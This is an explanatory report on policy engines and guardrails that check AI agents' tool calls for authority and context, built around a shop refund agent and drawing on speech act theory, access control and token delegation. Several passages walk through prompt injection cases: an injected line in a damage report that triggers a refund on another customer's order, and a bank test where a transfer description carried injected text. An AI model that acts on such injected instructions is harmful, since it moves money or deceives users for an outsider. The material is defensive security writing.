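# Guardrails and Policy Engines for AI Agents' Tool Calls: Checking Authority and Context

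## How a model's tool call becomes an action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. The software does this by calling tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order, send an email, delete a file, or refund a card payment. Companies put guardrails and policy engines between the model and the tools to stop calls that should not go through. They can do this because the model produces only text, which other code has to read and act on.

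### One trip round the loop

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived broken, and the shop's AI support agent has a refund tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides what happens next into five steps, and other vendors' systems work similarly.

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far, together with a list of tool definitions. A definition gives the tool's name, a description in plain English and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
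2. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. The application reads the message and runs the function of that name.
4. The application sends the model a second request, with the function's result added to the conversation.
5. The model writes its answer to the customer, or returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats.

For the kettle, the message in step 2 might look like this, with some bookkeeping left out:

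```
{"name": "process_refund",
 "arguments": {"orderId": "4471", "refundAmount": 45, "orderDate": "2026-11-14"}}
```

At this point no money has moved. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". If the application discards the message, there is no refund. So the natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3, after the model has produced specific values and before any function has run. A single response can contain several tool calls, and the check has to cover each of them.

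Step 4 is a second place to check, because a tool's result may contain text written by an outsider. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, includes a diagram of the cycle with both checks, one on the calls the model makes and one on the results it receives.

The application does not always control the step between a model's tool call and its execution. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished. Developers whose checks run in their own code cannot block these calls individually, but they can leave the tool disabled.

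### A shop with two refund rules

A post on Amazon's cloud security blog, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, contains a pair of refund rules that make a good running example. One rule permits a refund when the amount is less than $500. The other forbids a refund when more than 90 days have passed since the order. If both apply, the forbidding rule wins, and a call that no rule permits fails. (Cedar is the language AWS writes the rules in. Because the test is "less than", a refund of exactly $500 fails too.)

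In this example, the shop's agent has a tool called process_refund, which takes an order number, an amount and an order date. The current date is December 1, 2026. The model might produce the following four calls.

| What led to the call | Order | Amount | Order date | Result under the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's $45 kettle arrived broken | 4471 | $45 | November 14 | Permitted |
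| A damage report attached to the chat contains a line telling support staff to refund order 3908, which is someone else's | 3908 | $480 | November 20 | Permitted |
| The kettle again, but the model copies the price from a record that stores it in cents | 4471 | $4,500 | November 14 | Refused |
| A customer insists on $620 for a coffee machine bought in the summer, and the model gives in | 2216 | $620 | August 3 | Refused on both counts |

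The rules were written for cases like the coffee machine. The customer asked for something the shop does not give, and the model went along with the request, but the rules blocked it.

The rules caught the cents mistake only because the wrong number happened to be large. If the item had cost $4.50, the same mistake would have produced a refund of $450, which the rules would have allowed.

The damage report gets past both rules because its amount is under the limit and the order is recent. The tool is also one the agent is supposed to use. The call is wrong because whoever wrote that line had no right to ask for the refund, which neither rule checks. OpenAI's guide advises against making the model fill in arguments the code already knows. The guide offers this as a reliability tip, but it would help here too. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the application can supply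 the order number itself and offer the model a refund function with no parameters. A line about order 3908 then can't change which order is refunded.

### Prompt injection

The line in the damage report is a prompt injection, which is text that the model reads and treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. The author does not have to take part in the conversation and only needs to get the text into a web page, an email, an order note or anything else the agent will fetch.

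Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a form field and the database ran them. Programmers learned to send the commands and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives the system's instructions, the customer's words and the damage report as a single run of tokens, the word fragments it works on. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from "confused deputy", an old name for a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges for them.

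NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* concludes that the risk will remain whatever product a company buys, and that designers have to plan for it. For an agent with tools, the agency's worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the shop, that would be the fraudster using the refund screen directly.

An attack can cost very little. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test their security firm, Blue41, ran on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent the target a transfer of €0.02 with the injected text in the description field. When the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the records, including the description, and the model could mistake the description for an instruction. The result was a personalised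 phishing attempt inside the bank's own app.

That was a test, and known real-world attacks are still fairly few. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners nevertheless ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 edition of a widely used list of security risks. The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation.

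### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

The easiest response is to tell the model the rules. Developers already write a system prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation, and can add a rule such as "never refund $500 or more". OpenAI's guide recommends using the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function.

That sentence joins the same run of tokens as the customer's pleading and the doctored damage report, and the model's output depends on all of it together. No software compares the refund amount with 500. The tool definitions are part of the same run of tokens, because OpenAI inserts them into the system message as text. OpenAI's "strict mode" forces the model's arguments to match the schema, but this mostly constrains their shape. It can ensure that the amount is a number, but a schema that requires only a number will accept both 45 and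 4,500.

A few paragraphs of written policy can prevent most of a model's forbidden tool calls, but not all of them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on episodes built to draw out forbidden calls. The model made the forbidden call in over 98 percent of episodes without the policy and in 13 to 15 percent with it.

A prompt rule works less well when the model lacks the facts it needs to apply the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents an organisation's general rules but withheld details about the people and things involved. Human reviewers who read the record of each run found that violations fell from 95.3 percent of the risky cases to 40.7 percent. Some of the remaining violations surely came from missing facts rather than disobedience, since an agent can't apply a 90-day limit without knowing the order date. Agents in real shops will often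 lack such facts too, but separate software can look up the date.

Prompt rules are still useful. An agent that knows the refund limit will propose fewer bad refunds, and it can explain the limit to the customer. But the shop cannot count on the agent to follow the limit. AWS argues that the model's plan cannot be trusted, so the model cannot be what enforces limits on that plan. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) likewise places the application and its tools inside the trusted part of the system and the model outside it.

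### The check and its parts

"Guardrail" is a loose term for any check around a model that can block or change its inputs, outputs or tool calls. It covers two quite different kinds of product. Text filters read the model's inputs and outputs, looking for things like abuse or leaked personal data. Action checks read tool calls and decide whether the application may run them. A text filter might have caught the phishing message at Bunq, but it is not suited to deciding whether to allow a refund, and it may not receive the refund call at all. In NVIDIA's system, for example, a response that consists only of tool calls skips the output filters for text. This report covers action checks.

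Action checks borrow their terms from access control. A policy engine is software that evaluates a proposed action against stated rules and returns a decision. The decision point is the component that decides whether a call may run, and the enforcement point blocks or forwards the call accordingly. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the decision point into the policy engine and an administrator that passes the engine's decision to the enforcement point.

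In the shop, the decision point receives "refund $620 on order 2216, dated August 3" and returns a denial. The enforcement point, which is the code between steps 2 and 3, receives the denial and does not run the refund function. The distinction matters because the two break in different ways. The rules can be wrong, or the application can have another route to the refund function that skips the check even though the rules are right.

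### Principles from 1975

Most of the advice on building such checks is far older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, deals with computers shared by many people who should not all have the same powers. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, three of which come up constantly in work on agents.

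Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The support agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to change prices. If it has no tool for changing prices, no injected text can make it change them.

Complete mediation means that every access to a protected resource passes through the check. For the shop, that covers every refund, including a second one in the same conversation and one triggered by a retry after a crash. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also say designers should be suspicious of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed.

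The third principle, fail-safe defaults, is that the system denies access unless a rule grants it. The paper's reason is that a mistake in a rule that grants access usually leads to a refusal, which a user soon complains about, while a mistake in a rule that denies access usually lets something through, quite possibly unnoticed.

While building ScopeGate, a checker for agents' tool calls, Mellafe Zuvic found that an early version let through a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". A rule that refuses amounts greater than the limit doesn't stop a NaN payment, because NaN is not greater than anything. The corrected rule allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit, which excludes NaN.

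The other five principles need less room:

- Keep the mechanism small, so that people can inspect it line by line. Ordinary use will not reveal a hole that only an attacker would look for.
- Do not rely on keeping the design secret. The shop should be able to publish its $500 limit.
- Where feasible, require two keys held by different parties, as with a refund that also needs a manager's approval.
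- Share as little machinery as possible between users, since anything they share can leak information from one to another.
- Make the controls easy to use correctly. People who have to translate their intentions into an alien notation will make errors.

A check should also fail closed, which means it refuses the call when the check itself hits an error. This differs from fail-safe defaults, which cover calls that no rule mentions, because it applies when the policy engine has crashed or cannot read the call's arguments. In NVIDIA's tool checks, for example, a parsing error blocks the request just as a violation does. Failing closed also delays honest customers during an outage. If the shop's policy engine goes down on a Saturday, the woman with the broken kettle has to wait for her $45.

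## Tool calls as directives and the conditions for a valid one

"Refund order 4471" is a valid instruction when the shop's manager gives it, but not when a stranger phones and says the same words. Even the manager's instruction isn't valid if the shop has already refunded the order. Philosophers of language study such differences in speech act theory. A check on tool calls can test two conditions from this theory, that whoever asks has the authority to ask and that the circumstances are right.

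A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, warning, appointing or ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of such an act from its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content, that the door is shut, but differ in force, since the first is a question, the second a command and the third an assertion. Orders and requests are directives, utterances meant to get the addressee to do something.

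The encyclopedia also adapts a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective records everything he puts in the cart. The man has made a mistake if the cart doesn't match his wife's list, and the detective has made one if it doesn't match the detective's list. A tool call resembles the wife's list, and the later entry in the shop's log resembles the detective's. A proposed refund is therefore neither true nor false, and the check must determine whether the shop should carry it out.

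### Austin on misfires and abuses

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin set out "felicity conditions", the requirements an utterance must meet to do its job properly. Naming a ship or appointing an official depends on both authority and context. It takes, in the encyclopedia's summary, "an appropriate authority, speaking at the appropriate time and place".

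Austin sorted the failures into two classes. In a misfire, the act is not performed. Someone who stands in front of the liner QEII and declares it the Noam Chomsky has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. A bet also misfires if the other person doesn't accept it. In an abuse, the act is performed but is defective. A man who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise.

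The line in the damage report that tells support staff to refund someone else's order should misfire. A customer who lies about her kettle being broken commits an abuse. She is allowed to ask for a refund on her own order, and the refund goes through, but her request is insincere. The shop can't detect the lie with rules about amounts or dates, so it has to deal with it some other way, perhaps by asking for the kettle back.

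In software, an order from someone without authority misfires only if a programmer has arranged for it to. The man at the QEII fails without anyone having to stop him, since everybody goes on using the old name. But a refund function that doesn't check authority pays whoever asks.

### Searle's conditions for requests and orders

Austin's best examples are ceremonies. The American philosopher John Searle, in his 1969 book *Speech Acts*, also worked out conditions for everyday acts, including requests. The conditions for requests apply fairly well to a call to process_refund, with one exception.

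| Searle's condition on a request | What it would mean for a refund call |
|---|---|
| The content is a future act by the addressee | The call names the refund function and gives an order, an amount and a date |
| The addressee is able to do it | The function exists, and the payment system can return money to that card |
| It is not obvious that the addressee will do it anyway | The shop has not already paid or scheduled this refund |
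| The speaker wants it done | Nothing in the call can establish this |
| The utterance counts as an attempt to get the addressee to do it | The message is in the format that the application treats as a tool call |

An order also requires authority over the addressee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle and Daniel Vanderveken later held that commanding and requesting have the same aim, but only the person who commands acts in her capacity as someone in authority. For example, only some people can instruct the shop to pay $620, though anyone can ask it to.

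Authority has two parts. Role is the standing of the person or agent on whose behalf a call is made, and scope is the set of tools, argument values and amounts that the role permits. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich) takes three dimensions of a legal power from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: who qualifies to hold it, the manner and form in which they must exercise it, and the subject matter it covers. Qualification corresponds roughly to role, and subject matter to scope. A rule that large refunds need a signed form would be about manner.

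Each call in the refund example fails at least one of these conditions. The refund on order 3908 fails on role, because whoever wrote the line in the damage report has no authority to request it. The coffee machine refund fails on scope, because no one in the customer's position can receive $620, and on context, because the order is 120 days old. The $4,500 kettle refund also fails on scope, although the underlying fault was a copying error.

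Context includes whatever an instruction takes for granted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, when the agent's search returns two. The instruction presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. An agent's observations can show that a presupposition is true, show that it is false or leave it undecided. Here they show that it is false, because two reservations fit. By the paper's standard, the agent may cancel once it has seen that exactly one reservation fits, once the user has said which one they mean, or once it has disclosed the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. "Refund my kettle" also presupposes a single kettle order. Refunds are awkward to recover from customers, so a shop would be wise to settle any doubt about the order before paying.

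### Who is speaking?

To check authority, the software must first identify whose authority to check. For the kettle refund, it could be the model's, that of the customer making the request through the model, or nobody's.

The model is an obvious candidate for the speaker, because it chose the tool and wrote the arguments. It may have no intentions, but not every theory of speech acts requires them. In *Speech Acts*, Harris, Fogal and Moss describe a family of theories, functionalism, on which an utterance can get its purpose from its history. On Ruth Millikan's version, imperatives have the function of inducing action because earlier imperatives did induce it, and that success kept people using them. Developers train models to write tool calls because such messages get functions run, so a tool call might count as a directive for much the same reason. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*,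 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) also count some outputs of conversational systems as directives, such as a medical app telling its user to seek therapy, and they stay agnostic about whether such a system has a mind.

Those who think a speech act requires an intention will object to treating the model as the speaker. A more practical objection is that this brings back the confused deputy problem. The shop has given the support agent access to every refund under $500, so if the model is the speaker, the $480 refund on order 3908 comes from a speaker entitled to ask for it, and the call is valid.

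Treating the customer as the speaker gives the right result in that case, because the customer has no claim on order 3908. People already speak through others, as in a department Sileno and colleagues mention, where a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. A model that fills in a refund form for a customer could be doing something similar.

A tool call often includes details the customer never stated. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) analysed 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Directives made up 97.7 percent of the earlier prompts and 98.4 percent of the later ones, but the share that explicitly named the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points. These were ordinary chats rather than sessions with a refund agent, but if the shop's customers write the same way, the model has more to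 fill in. For example, a customer who types "kettle arrived smashed" has not specified whether the refund should be $45 or $4,500.

Many programmers would say that nobody is speaking in a tool call, because it is a few fields of data that a program parses, and the refund function does not recognise anyone's meaning. Speech act theory allows for this view. Someone who sings "I promise to meet you tomorrow" in the shower, just for fun, makes no promise, even if a friend overhears. Programmers have also validated function inputs for decades without using Austin's theory.

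However, input validation does not catch the refund on order 3908, because every value in the call is acceptable. The problem is where the request came from, and a program that treats the call only as input has nowhere to record its source. Saltzer and Schroeder were also writing about ordinary programs when they said a system must identify the source of each request.

All three answers have problems because they look for one party who both writes the call and supplies its authority, when these can be different parties. The model writes the call, and its authority comes from a principal, which is the person, agent or service that supplies it. For the kettle, the principal is the customer who bought it, acting within the limits the shop has set. How a principal delegates authority to an agent is a question for role checks. On this view, the check works the same way whichever theory of speech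 acts is right, and calling a tool call a directive implies nothing about whether machines have minds.

### An addressee that cannot decline

When one person directs another, the listener does much of the checking. A clerk who gets a phone call demanding $480 will ask who is calling, and a clerk whose manager orders something plainly improper can refuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider a directive correct if the listener has reason to pursue its goal.

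*Communications*, a chapter by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, formally defines when a directive is satisfied for software agents. The requested result must come about, and from the end of the utterance until then, the hearer must know how to bring it about and intend to do so. An order to open the door fails if the hearer can't open it or doesn't intend to.

An ordinary refund function has the know-how, in the sense that its code works, but it has no goals or intentions and cannot choose to refuse, so it pays any well-formed call. This is the main difference between a tool call and a directive to a person, and it is why a check is needed. The check has to supply the judgment that a human addressee would have used. A programmer can also write that judgment into the refund function, in which case the function contains the check.

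It also means that a request and an order have the same effect at the tool. Singh notes that a command succeeds only with subordinates, whereas one can request something of almost anyone. That is safe because people can refuse requests. The customer who insists on $620 for her coffee machine does no harm while she is talking to someone who can refuse. Once the model turns her request into a tool call, the call works as an order however politely she phrased it, so every tool call needs the authority that an order would need.

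### Being able, being allowed and having the power

Suppose the shop has told its trainee clerks not to issue refunds, but the refund button on one trainee's screen works. She presses it, and the money leaves the shop's account. Has the shop refunded the customer, or has it only lost money?

The answer depends on the difference between being physically able to do something, having permission to do it, and having the institutional power to do it. Having institutional power means that the institution treats the act as valid when that person performs it. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot drew this distinction in their 1996 paper on institutionalised power, and Artikis and Sergot applied it in software in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. Searle's formula for the rules that make such acts valid, which *Legal Power* quotes, is "X counts as Y in context C".

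The standard example comes from David Makinson. A church forbids its priest to marry an interfaith couple unless they promise to raise their children in the church's faith. He marries them without the promise. The church may punish him, but the marriage is valid because he had the power to perform it and lacked only permission. Jones and Sergot add that a priest too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power, though he lacks the ability.

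The trainee may be like the priest. If the shop's rules treat any refund from its tills as valid, the customer keeps the money and the trainee is reprimanded. If only a manager can grant a refund, the button still works the same way, but she has moved money without refunding anyone, and the shop can ask for it back.

Sileno and colleagues observe that computer systems generally treat permission to do something and the power to do it as the same thing. They cite the commands that grant privileges in MySQL databases and the "Permit" result in XACML, a language for access rules. When such a system denies a request, it also makes the action impossible. This is mostly what a shop wants for an agent's refunds, because blocking a forbidden refund leaves nothing to punish, and reprimanding a model afterwards would not bring back the money.

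The drawback is that "permitted" then means only that the software let the call through. The two refund rules permitted a $480 refund on order 3908, which the shop would never have allowed. Sileno and colleagues describe a larger case, fraud on digital markets, in which the infrastructure enables every transaction and people mostly recognise the scheme as forbidden only afterwards. A customer who collected five $400 refunds with five convincing stories would be a smaller example.

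Artikis and Sergot avoid the confusion by writing down the layers separately. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. At the level of ability, a consumer can send a payment order for price *P* only if the available balance *Av* is at least *P*. Further layers state who has which powers, what the rules permit, forbid or require, and what sanctions follow a breach. They include sanctions because they assume that nobody can inspect the agents' internals and that some agents will break the rules, by accident or on purpose. A shop that runs a language model has good reason to assume both.

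### KQML, FIPA and AgentSpeak

Engineers have built on speech act theory before. In the 1990s a research project called the Knowledge Sharing Effort produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, or KQML, in which programs sent each other messages labelled with the kind of act they performed. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, give an example in which agent A asks agent B whether Adam and Eve were married. In outline it looks like this:

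```
(ask-if
  :sender A  :receiver B
  :language Prolog  :ontology bible-genealogy
  :content "spouse(adam, eve)"
  :reply-with id1)
```

The message includes the sender and the type of act. The process_refund message, however, has a function name and arguments but no sender, so a check must use another source, such as the customer's login, to identify the person on whose behalf the model is making the call.

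Labrou and Finin gave each type of KQML message preconditions for the sender and the receiver. If the preconditions don't hold, the likely reply is "error" or "sorry". "Sorry" means that the receiver processed the message but has no answer to give, either because it could not find one or because it declined to give one. The 2002 standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) follows KQML closely. Its "refuse" message, with which a program declines to perform an action and gives a reason, is much more useful to the sender than "sorry".

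The preconditions were the weak point because they were about mental states. For instance, before A tells B something, A must believe it and must know that B wants to know. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) point out in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that there is no principled way to say what an arbitrary piece of software believes or wants, so nobody can establish whether it follows the rules. A shop that tried to enforce Searle's sincerity condition on tool calls would have the same problem, whereas software can look up an amount, an order date or the owner of an order.

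Vieira and colleagues avoid the problem by working within a single programming language, AgentSpeak, where an agent's beliefs are just entries in a database. This lets them define exactly what happens when a message arrives.

1. The agent takes a message from its inbox. The message has an identifier, a sender, a type and a content.
2. A function called SocAcc, for "socially acceptable", takes the sender, type and content and returns true or false. For an "achieve" message, which asks the receiver to bring something about, the function would normally test whether the sender has enough power over the receiver, or whether the receiver wishes to help anyway.
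3. If the result is false, the agent discards the message and sends no reply.
4. If the result is true, the agent looks for a plan that deals with the requested goal. It can use a plan only if the plan's stated context follows from its current beliefs.

Separate pieces of code handle authority at step 2 and circumstances at step 4. In the paper's example of firefighting robots, a commander asks the robot nearest the spreading fire to take up a new post. That robot could accept the order because of who sent it but have no plan that suits the situation.

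AgentSpeak also labels each belief with its source. A programmer can write a rescue plan that applies only if the agent itself saw someone drowning, or a plan that applies only if two named witnesses both reported cheating. This is an early form of provenance, the record of where a value or statement came from.

The language does not provide the body of SocAcc, so the programmer has to write it. The paper therefore specifies where the authority test goes and what information it receives, but not who has power over whom. Silently discarding messages is also a poor model for a shop's agent, which can't tell a refused call from a lost one unless it gets an answer.

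### Who uses this vocabulary now

It is mostly researchers who describe tool calls as speech acts. The developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and NVIDIA instead describes tools, schemas, policies and rails, but it contains the same ideas under other names. For example, a request in Cedar, the language of AWS's refund rules, specifies a principal, an action, a resource and a context.

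Language models have also made part of the older agent languages look unnecessary. Those languages made the force of every message explicit, such as whether it was a request. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts them with agents that write to each other in plain English. When a buyer's agent writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!", the shop's agent has to infer that this is a request.

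Speech act theory is still used in research on what agents say. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies felicity conditions to promises that language-model agents have no means of keeping, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the theory's categories to label dialogue between agents playing the game Among Us. Work on PolicyGuard, a checker that uses a language model as judge, describes company rules as conditions on speech acts.

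*IMPACT* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the system that uses this vocabulary most literally, simulates a dinner party in ancient Pompeii. Its ten agents, all running GPT-5.4, have roles such as host, guest and enslaved servant. Before an agent asks another to change its plans, it checks whether its role authorises the request. If so, the system builds a structured directive with a sender, recipients, a type, a place and a requested action, and the recipient can accept it, decline it or ask for clarification. Thirty-seven people rated the result more socially coherent and believable than two cut-down versions, but believability is a much lower standard than security. When a role does not authorise a directive, the system prompts the model to write dialogue without one, and the simulation did not include an attacker.

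## Role checks and on whose behalf the agent acts

A role check has to get the principal, the identity whose permissions it checks, from outside the tool call. Both the agent's and the user's identities are available, and a check that confuses them can allow refunds to the wrong people.

Authenticating an agent means confirming which program is calling, usually with a secret key that only that program holds. This stops a stranger's script from posing as the shop's support agent, and it lets the logs separate the agent's actions from those of staff. But the agent talks to thousands of customers and authenticates the same way for all of them. The refund on order 3908 and the refund for the kettle both came from the real support agent, so authentication doesn't distinguish between them.

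NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, "bound to and by the identity of the user or system operating the agent". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits how much authority the agent receives.

### From the customer's login to the policy engine

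AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how a refund call passes through its gateway, the enforcement point between the agent and its tools. The steps below use the kettle customer as the user.

1. The customer signs in. An identity provider, the service that handles the shop's logins, checks her password.
2. The provider issues a token, a short piece of text containing claims about her, and signs it with a private key.
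3. The application keeps the token. When the model produces a tool call, the application sends the call to the gateway with the token attached.
4. The gateway uses the provider's public key to confirm that the provider signed exactly this text, and checks that the token has not expired.
5. The gateway turns the token and the call into a question for the policy engine. The customer's identifier becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments go into the context. AWS attaches the token's claims to the principal as tags.
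6. The engine evaluates its rules, which can use both the tags and the arguments, and returns a decision.

The claims in her token might look like this, where "sub" is short for subject and "exp" is the expiry time:

```
{"sub": "customer-7731", "customer_tier": "Gold", "exp": 1796148000}
```

Another of AWS's sample rules allows a bulk discount only to Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. Suppose this Gold customer types "I'm Platinum, by the way". If the tier were a tool argument, the model might well fill in "Platinum", because her message is the only evidence it has, and she would pass the tier check. Her message can't affect the check when the tier comes from the token, because the model cannot alter the claim, and the signature would no longer match if anyone changed "Gold" to "Platinum".

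The order quantity has no such backing because it comes from the model's call. If the model writes 60 when the basket holds 6 items, the call still satisfies the rule.

A signature proves only that the provider made the claim when it issued the token. If the shop downgrades a Platinum customer at noon, her old token keeps the higher tier until it expires. Most access tokens also work for whoever presents them, including a thief. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. According to Jadhav's (2026) *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. For agents, the token should also stay out of the text the model reads. Injected text can still lead the model to propose a bad call, but it can't get the model to leak the token. MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's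 survey, works this way.

To stop the refund on order 3908, the shop still has to compare the customer in the token with the owner of the order. The request AWS sends to the policy engine does not include the owner, because its "resource" is the gateway and the order number is just another argument. The refund function can instead search for an order that has both this number and this customer's identifier. For order 3908, it would find no match and would not issue the refund.

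The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has a similar rule for identifiers such as a shopping cart number. Its *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker may guess or obtain an identifier, so having one does not prove who the caller is. The server should take the user's identity from the verified token and reject an identifier that belongs to someone else.

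### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper on the problem of that name, recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write files in a directory called SYSX so that it could collect usage statistics there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL, and one user gave that name for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

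According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The obvious patches did not work. Barring debugging files from SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to the directory, and banning the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

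A shop makes the same mistake when its agent uses one service account (an account that belongs to a program) that can refund any order. The agent takes the order number from the damage report and issues the refund with the account's permission. A sample rule in AWS's documentation would lead a careless reader to make this mistake. It permits refunds under $500 by a user named "refund-agent", which appears to be the program's account. The rule identifies the agent correctly and would allow the $480 refund on order 3908. The logs may not help much afterwards. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

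Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who had no capability for BILL could not give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. The shop's nearest equivalent to a capability is the refund function that takes no parameters and is tied to the order the customer has picked. But if the application gives the model such functions for twenty customers' orders, injected text can still lead the model to use the wrong one.

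### Using the user's rights, the agent's or both

Most companies will not rebuild their systems around capabilities. The simplest alternative is for the agent to act with exactly the user's rights. This handles the case of order 3908, but it gives the agent far too much access when the user has broad rights.

Suppose a support manager at the shop uses the same agent. She can refund up to $2,000 and change prices, while the agent's account allows only refunds under $500. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *A* is the set the agent may take, the shop can check each call against *A*, *U*, or their intersection *U* ∩ *A*, which contains only the actions both may take.

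| Rights the check uses | A customer's chat leads to a $480 refund on someone else's order | Injected text tells the manager's agent to change a price | The manager asks for a $900 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's (*A*) | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The user's (*U*) | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both (*U* ∩ *A*) | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The intersection is the best default. It costs the manager her $900 refund, but she can still issue that herself on the refund screen.

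The check needs care with customers, who have no right to move the shop's money. If *U* were a list of permissions in the payment system, it would be empty for the woman with the kettle, and the check would refuse her $45 refund. The shop has to define her rights as what she may ask for, namely refunds on her own orders. Once the check has passed, the refund function can pay her with the shop's payment credentials. Tymshare's compiler also properly used its own permission to write the statistics. It caused damage when it used that permission on a file the user had chosen.

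Even the intersection covers everything the customer might ever ask this agent to do. If the agent can also cancel orders, injected text could make it cancel all her orders, and a role check would allow it because she is entitled to cancel them. A token that covers only the current task reduces this risk if nobody can widen it later. CAPMAS, another system Zhou and Zhang survey, uses Macaroons, which are tokens that each holder can narrow but not widen.

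Macaroons rely on a keyed fingerprint function called HMAC. Anyone with the key can compute the fingerprint of a text, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the key. The shop's server starts with a secret key *K* and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "refund orders of customer-7731").

The application adds a limit, using the previous fingerprint as the new key:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order 4471 only").

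It passes on both texts and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The next holder can add "at most $45" in the same way. To remove "order 4471 only", that holder would need *s*₀, which it can't recover from *s*₁. The server has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain, confirm that the last fingerprint matches and apply every limit.

The cryptography does not determine the limits. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that selects permissions by how closely they match the task in meaning, and note that this selection may depend on a model. If the selection goes wrong and the token names order 3908, the token authorises the wrong refund, even though nobody can widen its permissions.

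### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules date from July 28, 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but implementations that offer it over HTTP should follow the specification. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Programs that communicate through standard input and output instead take their credentials from the environment they run in.

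Suppose a customer uses an outside shopping assistant, and the shop runs an MCP server that offers its refund tool. The assistant's first request has no token, so the server rejects it and tells the assistant where to find an authorization server. The customer signs in there through her browser and approves access. The assistant receives a token issued specifically for the shop's server and must send it with every request. The shop's server must reject expired tokens and any token issued for a different service.

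The server must not pass the customer's token to another company either. If it needs to call a payment firm, it has to use a separate token from that firm's authorization server. Otherwise the payment firm might assume the shop had already checked the token, and the request could appear in its logs under the wrong party. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived access tokens, to limit the damage if one leaks.

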